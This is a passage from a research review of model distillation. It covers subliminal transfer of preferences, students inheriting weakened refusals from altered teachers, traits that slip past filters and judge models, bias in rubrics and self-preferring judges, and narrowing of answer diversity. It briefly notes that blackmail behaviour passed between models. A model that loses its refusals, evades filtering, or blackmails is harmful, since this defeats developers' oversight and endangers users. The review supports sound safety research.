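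They also showed that low rank is only one way to get the effect. A rank-256 student learned almost nothing from 10,000 examples, but it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student once they penalised large changes to its weights. Adding new examples had a similar effect, but repeating old ones did not. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, though it needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 training. The Pythia study independently found transfer under full fine-tuning.

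So Nief and colleagues were right that subliminal learning depends on the training method, but calling it a LoRA artifact is too strong. Feng and colleagues suggest that penalties, low rank and varied data all favour simple solutions. A student can fit the teacher's numbers by memorising many small patterns or by making one general change that produces them all, and the general change also transmits the preference. This fits the steering-vector account, as does Nief and colleagues' finding that, at ranks below 64, a single direction in the learned correction reproduced most of the effect.

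For each rank, Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so their percentages show what is possible rather than what a developer should expect. A developer would choose settings that perform well on the task, and these may transfer the preference less strongly. Tests can also underestimate the effect. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word but brought their teacher's animal into unrelated stories.

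### Transfer ratios for weakened refusals

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied refusal of harmful requests, a trait that matters more than favourite animals. They altered the activations of two chat models to weaken their refusals by different amounts. Each altered teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a copy of the original model trained on the answers. Control students trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

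| Model and strength of alteration | Teacher complied | Student complied | Control student complied | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medium | 45% | 5% | 2% | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, strong | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medium | 59% | 25% | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, strong | 83% | 41% | 6% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, strongest | 92% | 60% | 6% | 0.61 |

Llama students kept most of their refusals until the teacher had lost nearly all of its own, whereas Qwen students lost theirs steadily as their teachers did. The test used only 100 harmful requests, so small differences mean little, but the control students show that training on harmless answers in general did not cause the loss of refusals.

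It is less clear that the transfer was subliminal. König and colleagues removed repetitive and broken answers but did not check whether the remaining ones showed the trait. A teacher with weakened refusals might also drop warnings from its advice on medicines or agree more readily with the user, and a student could learn these habits from what the answers say. König and colleagues also did not train a student from a different model, which would have helped distinguish this kind of learning from subliminal transfer. Their ratios are best read as measuring how much weakened refusal passes through harmless-looking answers, whether or not the transfer is subliminal.

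### Phantom transfer and leaky filters

The same question applies to phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues reported in 2026. A teacher model was prompted to strongly like something, such as a country, and then answered everyday instructions. A rule-based filter and a judge model that knew the target removed answers that seemed to reveal the liking. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it, including those from other model families.

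Later work suggests that the filter was imperfect, so this result is not strong evidence for a hidden signal that works without shared weights. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers, and that both judge models and people could often identify the target by reading the answers. Two of these studies attribute the transfer between model families to the traces, and Feng and colleagues' own results support this explanation. Gisler and colleagues were also concerned about such traces, so they had their teacher paraphrase fixed sentences instead of writing its own answers.

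Phantom transfer is thus probably in large part a result of imperfect filtering. It still matters to developers because even a filter set up to look for the right thing failed to remove enough. Better detection could in principle catch faint associations, but lists of numbers need a different remedy because a reader would find nothing objectionable in them. Some of the effect might still be subliminal when teacher and student are the same model. Phantom transfer was stronger with low-rank training than with full fine-tuning, as in the number experiments.

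### How much of real inheritance this explains

Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, and models of different sizes cannot have the same weights. Most of the traits described in earlier sections also passed between model families, including opinions from Llama teachers to OLMo students and blackmail behaviour from Gemma to Nemotron. Students can pick up style without a hidden signal, because they train directly on the teacher's headings and phrases. Subliminal learning in the strict sense therefore probably explains little of what one company's model passes to another's.

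Hidden signals could explain more of the transfer when a company trains a model on the output of an earlier version with the same starting weights, or combines several specialists made from one base model. Small developers who fine-tune a model on its own answers also have a teacher and student with the same starting weights, and they often use low-rank training. Large developers have enough data that full fine-tuning may not protect them. However, the teachers in these experiments, like those in the experiments on values, had unusually strong leanings, so it is still unknown how strongly ordinary preferences would pass on.

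On-policy distillation, where the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for the student's own text, may transmit preferences more readily than training on written answers. The Pythia study found that it transferred preferences in fewer training steps, and that a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of animal words. Teachers with a preference for bears gave words for bears a higher probability even where the text had nothing to do with animals. Leaving 43 animal words out of the training objective sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. A developer could therefore find part of the signal by inspecting the probabilities, but would miss it by inspecting only the text.

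*Beyond Owls* (2026) provides the best evidence of what happens with realistic data. It trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in words, then had it answer everyday instructions. A student that started as the original Qwen3.6 model and trained on these answers became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, while a control student did not improve after training on answers the teacher gave before it learned to count letters. A Nemotron student trained on the improved teacher's answers scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

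## Rubric choices passed from teacher to student

A teacher model can shape a student by writing the rubric that a judge uses to score the student's answers, even if the student never copies anything the teacher writes. The teacher chooses which criteria to include, how to word them and how much weight to give each, and these rubric choices determine what counts as a good answer.

Choosing criteria differs from applying them correctly. If a criterion requires an answer to name three signs of dehydration, a judge that passes an answer naming only two has made a mistake that anyone can confirm by counting. A rubric that doesn't mention dehydration isn't wrong in the same way, since a doctor might reasonably think other points matter more. But some omissions reflect a lack of skill. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of explaining blockchain to one's grandparents,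 where a good answer avoids jargon even though the request doesn't say so. A model that leaves this out of its rubric has probably overlooked the need to avoid jargon, and may not prefer jargon at all.

### From principles to rubrics

In Constitutional AI, people wrote a list of principles and a model applied them to answers on any subject. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, contains GPT-4's ratings of answers on general qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In both cases people chose the standards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write the standards as well as apply them. GPT-4o wrote a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, o3-mini did the same for science questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the student's answers.

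Their basic reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores, divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version produced better students overall.

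In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) arrange methods by how much their criteria adapt. Constitutional AI uses the same principles for every prompt, *Rubrics as Rewards* and OpenRubrics use new criteria for each prompt, and systems such as EvoLM also revise the criteria as the student changes. Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the student together risks feedback loops.

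Developers have also begun to distil rubric writing. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to write rubrics from 19,000 examples written by Qwen3-32B. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) distils both a rubric writer and a judge from a teacher, then uses them to train another model. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the student writes rubrics from the question alone and learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that also has a reference answer. A teacher's priorities could therefore pass to a small rubric writer and from there to every model trained on its rubrics.

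### Two rubrics for one question

Suppose a parent writes that their two-year-old has had a fever of 39°C since last night and asks what to do. Answer A lists the warning signs that call for a doctor and explains at length how to care for the child at home. Answer B gives the same warning signs in two lines, then asks whether the child is drinking and whether there is a rash. Both answers are acceptable. Two teachers write rubrics with the same four criteria but weight two of them differently.

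| Criterion | Met by | Weight in first rubric | Weight in second rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs | A and B | 5 | 5 |
| Explains care at home | A | 4 | 2 |
| Asks about other symptoms | B | 2 | 4 |
| Is short enough to read at a glance | B | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of answer A** | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| **Score of answer B** | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

Suppose a student gives answers like A half the time and like B the other half. If $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1, the formula for an ideally tuned model predicts that training on the first rubric will raise the share of answers like A to 70%, while training on the second will lower it to 8%.

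GRPO, which Gunjal and colleagues used, is less sensitive to the size of the score gap between two kinds of answer. It takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the student writes four answers of each kind, the better kind gets +1 and the worse kind gets −1, whether the gap is 0.08 or 0.25. A slight difference in rubric weights can therefore push two students strongly toward opposite kinds of answer.

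If the teachers weight home care and questions this way throughout the training set, one student will learn to explain home care and the other to ask questions. The first student's answers will probably also grow longer, although its rubric gives a point for brevity. Neither rubric checks medicine doses, so the students lose no reward for getting them wrong.

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), the choice of rubric criteria affected how essays by language models compared with essays by Korean students. The models' essays got higher totals because they scored better on formal features and organisation, but the students had the highest or joint-highest averages for both creativity criteria and for natural phrasing. Readers agreed only weakly on those three criteria, so a developer who kept only criteria that readers apply consistently would make the rubric favour the models'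 strengths even more.

### Writing the criteria

Models given the same task can write very different rubrics. In *Revibing Code from Papers* (2026), Claude Code and Gemini wrote tests for software that coding agents, including Claude Code, would rebuild from research papers. Claude Code wrote an average of 35.1 tests per system, and Gemini wrote 10.25. The paper notes that Claude Code may pick out the same features when writing tests as when rebuilding the software, which would give it an advantage.

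Different criteria can lead to similar scores. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen3.5 model on 200 agent-safety tasks and found broadly similar scoring patterns. A human-revised version was generally stricter than the models' own rubrics.

Rubrics also differ by chance. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics for each of 100 coding tasks. The share of weight on each broad aspect of quality hardly changed, but the specific criteria did. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with one rubric, and two of the rubric sets ranked four candidate solutions identically in only 33 of the tasks. One rubric from each of two authors is therefore weak evidence of how the authors differ. The division of weight is better evidence of a preference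 because it hardly changed between attempts.

Model-written rubrics differ more systematically from human ones. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with model-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that generated medical rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria.

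*PanCanBench* (2026) found that model-written rubrics for questions about pancreatic cancer raised scores by an average of 17.9 points compared with human-curated rubrics, but 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. This stability is only limited reassurance about training, where the rubric ranks several attempts by one student. Those attempts probably differ much less in quality than 22 separate models do, so small differences in the criteria could matter more.

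In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its answers to 105 medical questions to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, then scored the edited answers on expert rubrics. Meeting Qwen3.8-27B's criteria did not improve scores on the expert rubrics, and meeting Opus 5's improved them slightly. But edits that made answers fail the models' criteria also made them fail many of the experts' criteria. So the model-written rubrics were better for detecting bad answers than for improving good ones. A single edit is only a rough substitute for training, but the results suggest that a student model could learn to satisfy its teacher's criteria without satisfying a doctor's.

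Gaps in a rubric can be worse than differences in taste. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In the paper's method, a model looks for bad answers that pass and then, in a separate role, repairs the rubric to catch them. Students trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. The content of a rubric can therefore change the student considerably, even when the same model writes it.

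Giving whoever writes the rubric a reference answer also helps. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made altered versions, and measured how often judges scored the approved answer higher. Judges favored the approved answer more often with rubrics based on reference answers than with rubrics written from the question alone, and least often with no rubric. This shows that the rubrics help judges spot damaged answers, which is easier than choosing between two acceptable ones.

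A reference answer can also introduce preferences. One of Gunjal and colleagues' questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents but recommends giving about 150 over the first four hours, and the rubric makes that recommendation an essential criterion. If another model wrote the reference answer, its judgment about how cautious to be would reach the student through the rubric.

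### Setting the weights

Weighting the criteria in a rubric had little effect on overall quality in two tests. Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional. The student scored 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested rubrics for ranking search results. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered agreement with people from 79.3% to 79.0%, while removing negative criteria lowered it to 72.8%.

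Weights could still affect preferences despite these results. If one answer meets every criterion that another meets and at least one more, any set of positive weights ranks it higher. Weights can reverse the order only when each answer meets a criterion the other misses, as with the two answers about the fever. They may therefore rarely affect whether good answers rank above bad ones, but may affect which kind of good answer the student learns to give. An overall score can hide this effect, because a student that explains and a student that asks questions may earn the same total.

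Some systems give certain criteria much more influence than a weighted sum would. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, so other merits can't make up for the failure. Answer B would get no reward if the teacher had labelled home care as essential. When a judge instead gives one overall rating, it combines the criteria itself, so a developer can read the labels in the rubric but can't see how much each one counted.

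### Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion

A judge's preferences can affect the score even when the criteria leave no room for opinion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. For each judge, the paper divides the rate at which it wrongly passed criteria that its own answers had failed by the same rate for answers from unrelated models. If the rates were 15% and 10%, the ratio would be 1.5, so the judge would be 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the answer was its own.

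On instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most could have been due to chance. On programming tasks, most judges clearly favoured themselves, several by more than 50%. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates. Because a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio remained above 7 in the three hardest groups.

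HealthBench has no program to check whether an answer meets a criterion, so the majority verdict of five judges served as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated its own by more than 4. The two Llama judges were less likely to mark their own failures as passes than those of unrelated models. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on criteria that deduct points, all of which are hard to check with a program.

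The judges in this study scored their own answers, whereas a teacher scores its student's. Preference leakage gives some reason to expect similar leniency towards students trained on the judge's text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favour models from their own family when comparing pairs of answers without rubrics. The effect hardly changed when they controlled for estimated quality, length and stylistic similarity. It averaged 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0.

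Awuni and colleagues linked much of the family effect to predictable text, whereas Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to answer length and to a judge's ability to recognise its own writing, and less closely to predictability. Self-preference and preference for related models may therefore work differently.

The best evidence that a judge's preferences reach the student comes from Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions and rubrics and changed only the judge. HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 33.9% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 25.7% before training. The student judged by DeepSeek-V3.1 did better than the one judged by GPT-4o mini on communication, emergency referrals and seeking more information, but worse on hedging, complex responses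 and tasks involving data.

Answer length varied even more. On a subset of 1,000 questions, answers averaged 3,016 characters after training with the Gemini judge and 4,742 with GPT-OSS-120B, up from 1,610 in the untrained model. When answers could be long, the student trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.2% on the full set. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 20.8% on the subset, below the untrained model's 26.6%.

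GPT-4o mini was both one of the training judges and the evaluator, but regrading with a model from another family gave similar rankings. Each judge in this experiment read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, so the differences could come from how the judges weighted the criteria as well as how they assessed each one. The experiment also didn't measure whether the judges' own answers had the same strengths as their students' answers, so it shows that students follow their judge's scores but not that they resemble the judge. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* shows more directly that a judge's preference for an animal can reach a student through scores alone, though it detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

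### Inspection, panels and disagreement among experts

An advantage of rubrics is that people can read and edit them, unlike the numbers inside a reward model. A hospital that wants its model to ask more questions can raise one weight in the rubric. Yu, Wang and colleagues also reduce the judge's role by having a model extract a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compare it with the correct value. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it.

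Large sets of criteria are harder to inspect. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset contains about 155,000 criteria, far more than a small team could review one by one. Reading a sample would reveal odd criteria but might not reveal that a model consistently gives too little weight to asking questions. A developer could find such a pattern by sorting the criteria by topic and adding up the weights. A missing criterion is harder to notice because someone has to think of it first.

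Using several models helps with both writing rubrics and judging. In *From Relevance to Utility*, having several models write the rubric instead of one raised agreement with people by 1.6 points. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) draws criteria from the answers of several teachers and records where they disagree. In one case, two of four teachers supported a criterion requiring proof by induction, while the other two used direct computation. A developer can treat such a criterion as a matter of taste instead of rewarding every student for meeting it.

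Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a medical study in which a panel of judges agreed with clinicians only slightly better than single judges did. Averaging judges' ratings can also produce a worse student than using the best judge alone. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues averaged the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek, the student scored 30.7%, compared with 29.6% and 33.8% when they used each judge separately. Ignoring the 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 34.7%, but the researchers caution that this may discard cases in which one judge noticed a danger that the other missed.

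Human experts don't offer a single correct standard either. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and a model. So a rubric that differs from one doctor's view isn't necessarily biased. But the priorities of a hundred doctors would partly balance out, as the quirks of human annotators do, while a single model applies the same priorities to every rubric it writes.

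### Changing only the author

Testing whether students inherit rubric choices would require changing only the rubric's author and then measuring what the trained students prefer. No published experiment appears to have done this. Gunjal and colleagues came closest by having six models write rubrics for the same HealthBench questions without reference answers. Students trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2%, those trained on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's rubrics scored 31.1%, and the other four fell in between. In a separate comparison, students trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained on model-written rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%.

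These figures measure the students' overall performance, not whether GPT-4o's student prioritized the same things as GPT-4o. The two students could have quite different habits even though performance differed little between human and model-written rubrics.

A direct test could use two copies of one model, one prompted to value explanation and the other to value asking questions. Each copy would write several rubrics per question to average out the variation that Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed. A judge from an unrelated model family would check the criteria one at a time so that it couldn't reweight them. Researchers would then count how often each student explains or asks when given new questions, and calculate the transfer ratio.

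## Whether distillation narrows one model's range of answers

A feedback-tuned model that is asked the same question 16 times will often give much the same answer each time. This similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt is called within-model homogeneity. It differs from similarity between models, since two models can each repeat themselves and still disagree with each other.

A strong preference makes a model's answers somewhat less varied. A model that recommends staying near the ageing parents in 95% of its answers gives less varied advice than one that does so in 60%. But a model can also repeat itself in ways that no rater judged, such as always comparing time to a river. A student might learn this narrowness from its teacher, or it might have become just as narrow without distillation.

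### Three measures and four answers

Suppose a model answers the question about the job offer four times:

- Stay near your parents.
- Stay close to your parents.
- Remain near your family.
- Take the job.

The simplest measures count word sequences. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. These answers contain 12 pairs, 10 of them different, so the score is 0.83. That suggests a lot of variety, although three of the four answers give the same advice.

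Another measure is the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is zero when the embeddings point the same way. If the distance is 0.1 between any two of the three answers that recommend staying, and 0.7 between each of them and "Take the job", the average over all six pairs is 0.4.

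It is also possible to estimate how many different answers the model effectively has:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_a p_a^2}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of answers of kind $a$, and the sum is the chance that two independent answers are of the same kind. If three of the four answers are for staying and one is for leaving, the sum is 0.625 and $N$ is 1.6. $N$ would be 1 if all four answers agreed and 4 if they all differed. Someone has to sort the answers into kinds before calculating $N$. The Vendi Score avoids this step by using the embeddings, and with the distances above it is about 2.1.

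Embedding distance depends on both what an answer recommends and how it is presented. Two long answers with the same headings but opposite conclusions can be close together, so a small distance between a model's answers to a contested question is weak evidence that they share one view.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 family from its base model through each later stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. They removed any written-out reasoning before measuring the distance between answers.

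The family has three branches. Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct went through SFT on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included several GPT models. Both then went through DPO and RL. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL. The table shows how much of the base model's average embedding distance remained.

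| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38% | 62% | |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% | |
| After RL | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The base model gave about 3.4 effectively different answers in 16 attempts, as measured by the Vendi Score, while the final Think and Instruct models gave about 1.8. On story prompts, Think's stories became more similar, but their wording became more varied. Embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a length-corrected count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

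Karouzos and colleagues report that variety fell most on prompts about contested values, but their figures are mixed. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's distance between answers. It lost 80% on a news summarisation task, but only 48% on WildBench, which the researchers also class as a test of values. Using a classifier, they found that Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, and Instruct's slightly less. Some of the fall on PRISM may therefore come from shared layout and phrasing. Bhatia and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the positions themselves narrowed, as their student model became more neutral on immigration after training on GPT-3.5's conversations.

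### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

A model's range of answers can shrink because it has stopped making mistakes. If a base model solves a problem in half its attempts and gives assorted wrong answers in the rest, a student that solves it every time will look less varied without having lost anything useful. Narrowing is harmful when it removes acceptable alternatives, such as a second way to prove a theorem or the case for taking a job when a user asks whether to accept it.

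Karouzos and colleagues separated the two by measuring distance over all the answers and then over the correct ones alone. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the loss remained after leaving out the mistakes. In their summary, they give a somewhat lower share for mathematics, 57% to 64%. The share was 83% for instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and under 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The HumanEval estimate is based on little data because the base model solved few of the problems in any of its 16 attempts.

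Losing correct alternatives can make voting less useful. In voting, developers sample several solutions and keep the most common answer, as they often do to improve accuracy. This helps only if the model's errors differ from one attempt to the next. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Voting raised an RL-Zero model's score by 15 points. It raised the score of the Think model, which was prevented from reasoning before it answered, by 7 points. The Think model's correct solutions were also about half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

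Stories and advice have no wrong answers to remove, but a base model can go off topic, as the Llama base model did when it drifted from George W. Bush to plant breeders' rights, and such text would score well on variety. A judge model rated the final Think model's stories above the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so part of the lost variety was probably text that no user would want. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it had changed little from the base model. Its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, and it solved 50% to 61% of the arithmetic problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

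### What the Olmo branches leave open

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to avoid distilling from only one or two teachers. Their comparison gives limited support for this advice because the Think and Instruct data differ not only in the number of teachers, but also in subject matter, in whether they include reasoning, and in whether they teach the model to use software tools.

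Instruct's SFT also started from the Think model after its SFT, rather than from the base model. Think had already lost 62% of the variety by then, so Instruct's SFT raised retained variety from 38% to 62%, leaving the 38% shortfall. This is good evidence that SFT can widen a model's range again, but weaker evidence about how many teachers a developer needs, because a new set of answers from two different teachers might have had a similar effect.

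The researchers also did not measure how varied QwQ's and R1's answers were, so Think may have a narrower range of answers than its teachers, or about the same range.

The large drop during Instruct's DPO is also hard to attribute to one cause. Karouzos and colleagues point to the DPO objective, which favours answers to which a model already assigns high probability. But Qwen 3 32B wrote many of the preferred answers, so training on an additional teacher's output may also have contributed.

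To test whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing, the researchers made the Think models answer directly. On most tasks the variety hardly changed. The paper concludes that it never recovers, but its figures show the distance roughly doubling on the three summarisation tasks. The judge rated those summaries much lower, so the added variety may have been of little use. Most of the narrowing still seems to be in the weights, where changing the answer format cannot undo it.

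### Convergence already present in the base model

A student model's narrow range of answers might not come from its teacher. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that pretraining creates a model's favourite answers and that SFT only reveals and strengthens them.

One experiment used 100 open-ended requests and 50 answers to each from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers was already 0.71 to 0.81, depending on the model. After DPO and RL, it was 0.81 to 0.84. The comparison leaves out the base models, which need special prompts to answer such requests, so it cannot show whether SFT made the answers similar. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, DPO and RL removed about a third of the distance between answers that remained after SFT.

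In the next experiments, Fortier and colleagues changed the training data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test subjects: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The 30 metaphors taught the model the format "X is a Y". The model then wrote 100 metaphors about each subject. For four of the five subjects, one image was clearly the most common, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, a subject's most common image appeared in 39% of its metaphors.

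They then added one metaphor per subject to the training data and trained again:

| Image in the added example | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's existing favourite | Appeared in 48% to 92% of metaphors |
| Its sixth most common image | Appeared in 1% to 12% |
| An implausible one, such as time as a sandwich | Did not take hold |

A single example raised the favourite's average share from 39% to 69%, so part of the 48% to 92% in the top row was there before that example was added. Still, one example in nearly a thousand had a large effect when it agreed with what the model already tended to write.

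Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, but their own follow-up weakens this claim. When they repeated the implausible metaphor about time, the model began to adopt it after five to seven copies, which is less than 1% of the training data. A teacher that compared time to a sandwich would do so in far more than seven of the answers a developer collects. The implausible examples also slightly lowered the average share of the old favourites, to 32%.

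Models with no fine-tuning provide stronger evidence for latent convergence. The Llama 3.1 base model produced varied images when given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of its metaphors used a river. With the same opening, the Olmo 3 base model called time a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and the Qwen3 base model did so in 76%. The weights had not changed, so the models must already have had these tendencies.

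But a model's favourite metaphor depends on the prompt. The Llama model used the river 82% of the time when the prompt gave three well-worn metaphors as examples. When the three examples were less conventional, it used the river 27% of the time and spread most of its metaphors over 26 other images. Favourites also differed between the base model, the fine-tuned model and the version Meta released. A base model seems to contain several narrow ranges of answers and some wide ones, so a teacher's data could influence which of them the student uses.

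A base model's favourite answer may have come from other models, through chatbot output on the web or the instructions and worked reasoning that Olmo 3 saw before SFT. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining text, so they cannot say how much of the preference for the river metaphor came from human writers. They also used Claude to write the metaphors they used for fine-tuning, which makes their SFT a small case of distillation.

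### Where the two studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the scale of the interventions. Fortier and colleagues changed a few examples in a set of about a thousand and acknowledge that they did not test broad shifts in the data. Karouzos and colleagues compared sets of more than two million examples. A student model can fail to pick up a single odd metaphor even if training on two million answers from two teachers changes its whole range of answers.

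Latent convergence could also explain why Think and Instruct ended at similar levels, with 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how abruptly a model loses variety, but not how much it has left at the end. This agrees with Fortier and colleagues, who doubt that more diverse fine-tuning data would solve the problem. The similar final levels are weak evidence, though, because the two branches share a base model and a first round of SFT.

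They do conflict over what SFT does. After SFT, Think and Instruct followed checkable instructions about equally well, at 78% and 79%, but Instruct had kept far more variety. If SFT only switched on an assistant with a fixed, narrow range, any data that produced a working assistant should narrow the model about equally. The choice of data therefore affects how much variety a model keeps, at least during SFT.

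The prompting results, however, suggest that the 62% loss overstates the two teachers' effect. A base model answers more narrowly as soon as the prompt sounds like an assistant. Karouzos and colleagues measured theirs without such a prompt, so some of the difference may reflect the switch to an assistant's manner, which any teacher would have caused. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." to the prompt and measuring the base model again would give a fairer baseline. Training copies of that model on the same prompts, with answers from one teacher, ten teachers, or people, would then test the teachers' effect directly.

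### Students compared with their teacher

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, directly compared how varied teachers' and students' answers were, though with very small models. They distilled 20 students from one GPT-2 teacher using biomedical questions, then sampled 20 answers from the teacher and from each student. The students were almost indistinguishable from one another and close to the teacher. Their answers were about as varied as the teacher's, or very slightly more.

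All 20 students had the same starting weights and trained on the same teacher answers, so their similarity mostly shows that repeating a training run gives a similar model. When Cui and Pei added small random changes to the starting weights, the students differed much more.

In another experiment in the same paper, students trained on one sampled answer per question gave a narrower range of answers than their teacher, which Cui and Pei attribute to the single answer. Suppose a teacher recommends staying near the parents 80% of the time and taking the job 20% of the time. A student that memorises one sampled answer will recommend staying every time or never. With five samples, there is a 67% chance that at least one recommends the job. In their tests, training on five answers per question roughly doubled a measure of how well the student's variability tracked the teacher's, but only from 0.07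 to 0.14. The paper does not explain why its other students were not narrower than the teacher.

Training on answers that are more varied than the student's own should widen its range. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) confirmed this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using human answers instead of a teacher's. They asked four small chat models to answer three opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three models began with about one-third to two-thirds as many effective answers as real respondents. After SFT on roughly 3,000 or more human answers, the typical variety of all four models was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

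Fine-tuning on small amounts of data could make a model's answers less varied. One Qwen model began close to the human level of variety, but early in training its effective number of answers on one survey fell by more than half before recovering. Fine-tuning also reduced variety on programming tasks, where the two Qwen models began with more varied solutions than human programmers.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the two ranges can differ. Let $C_T$ be the chance that two of the teacher's answers to a prompt are the same, and $C_S$ the same chance for the student. Then

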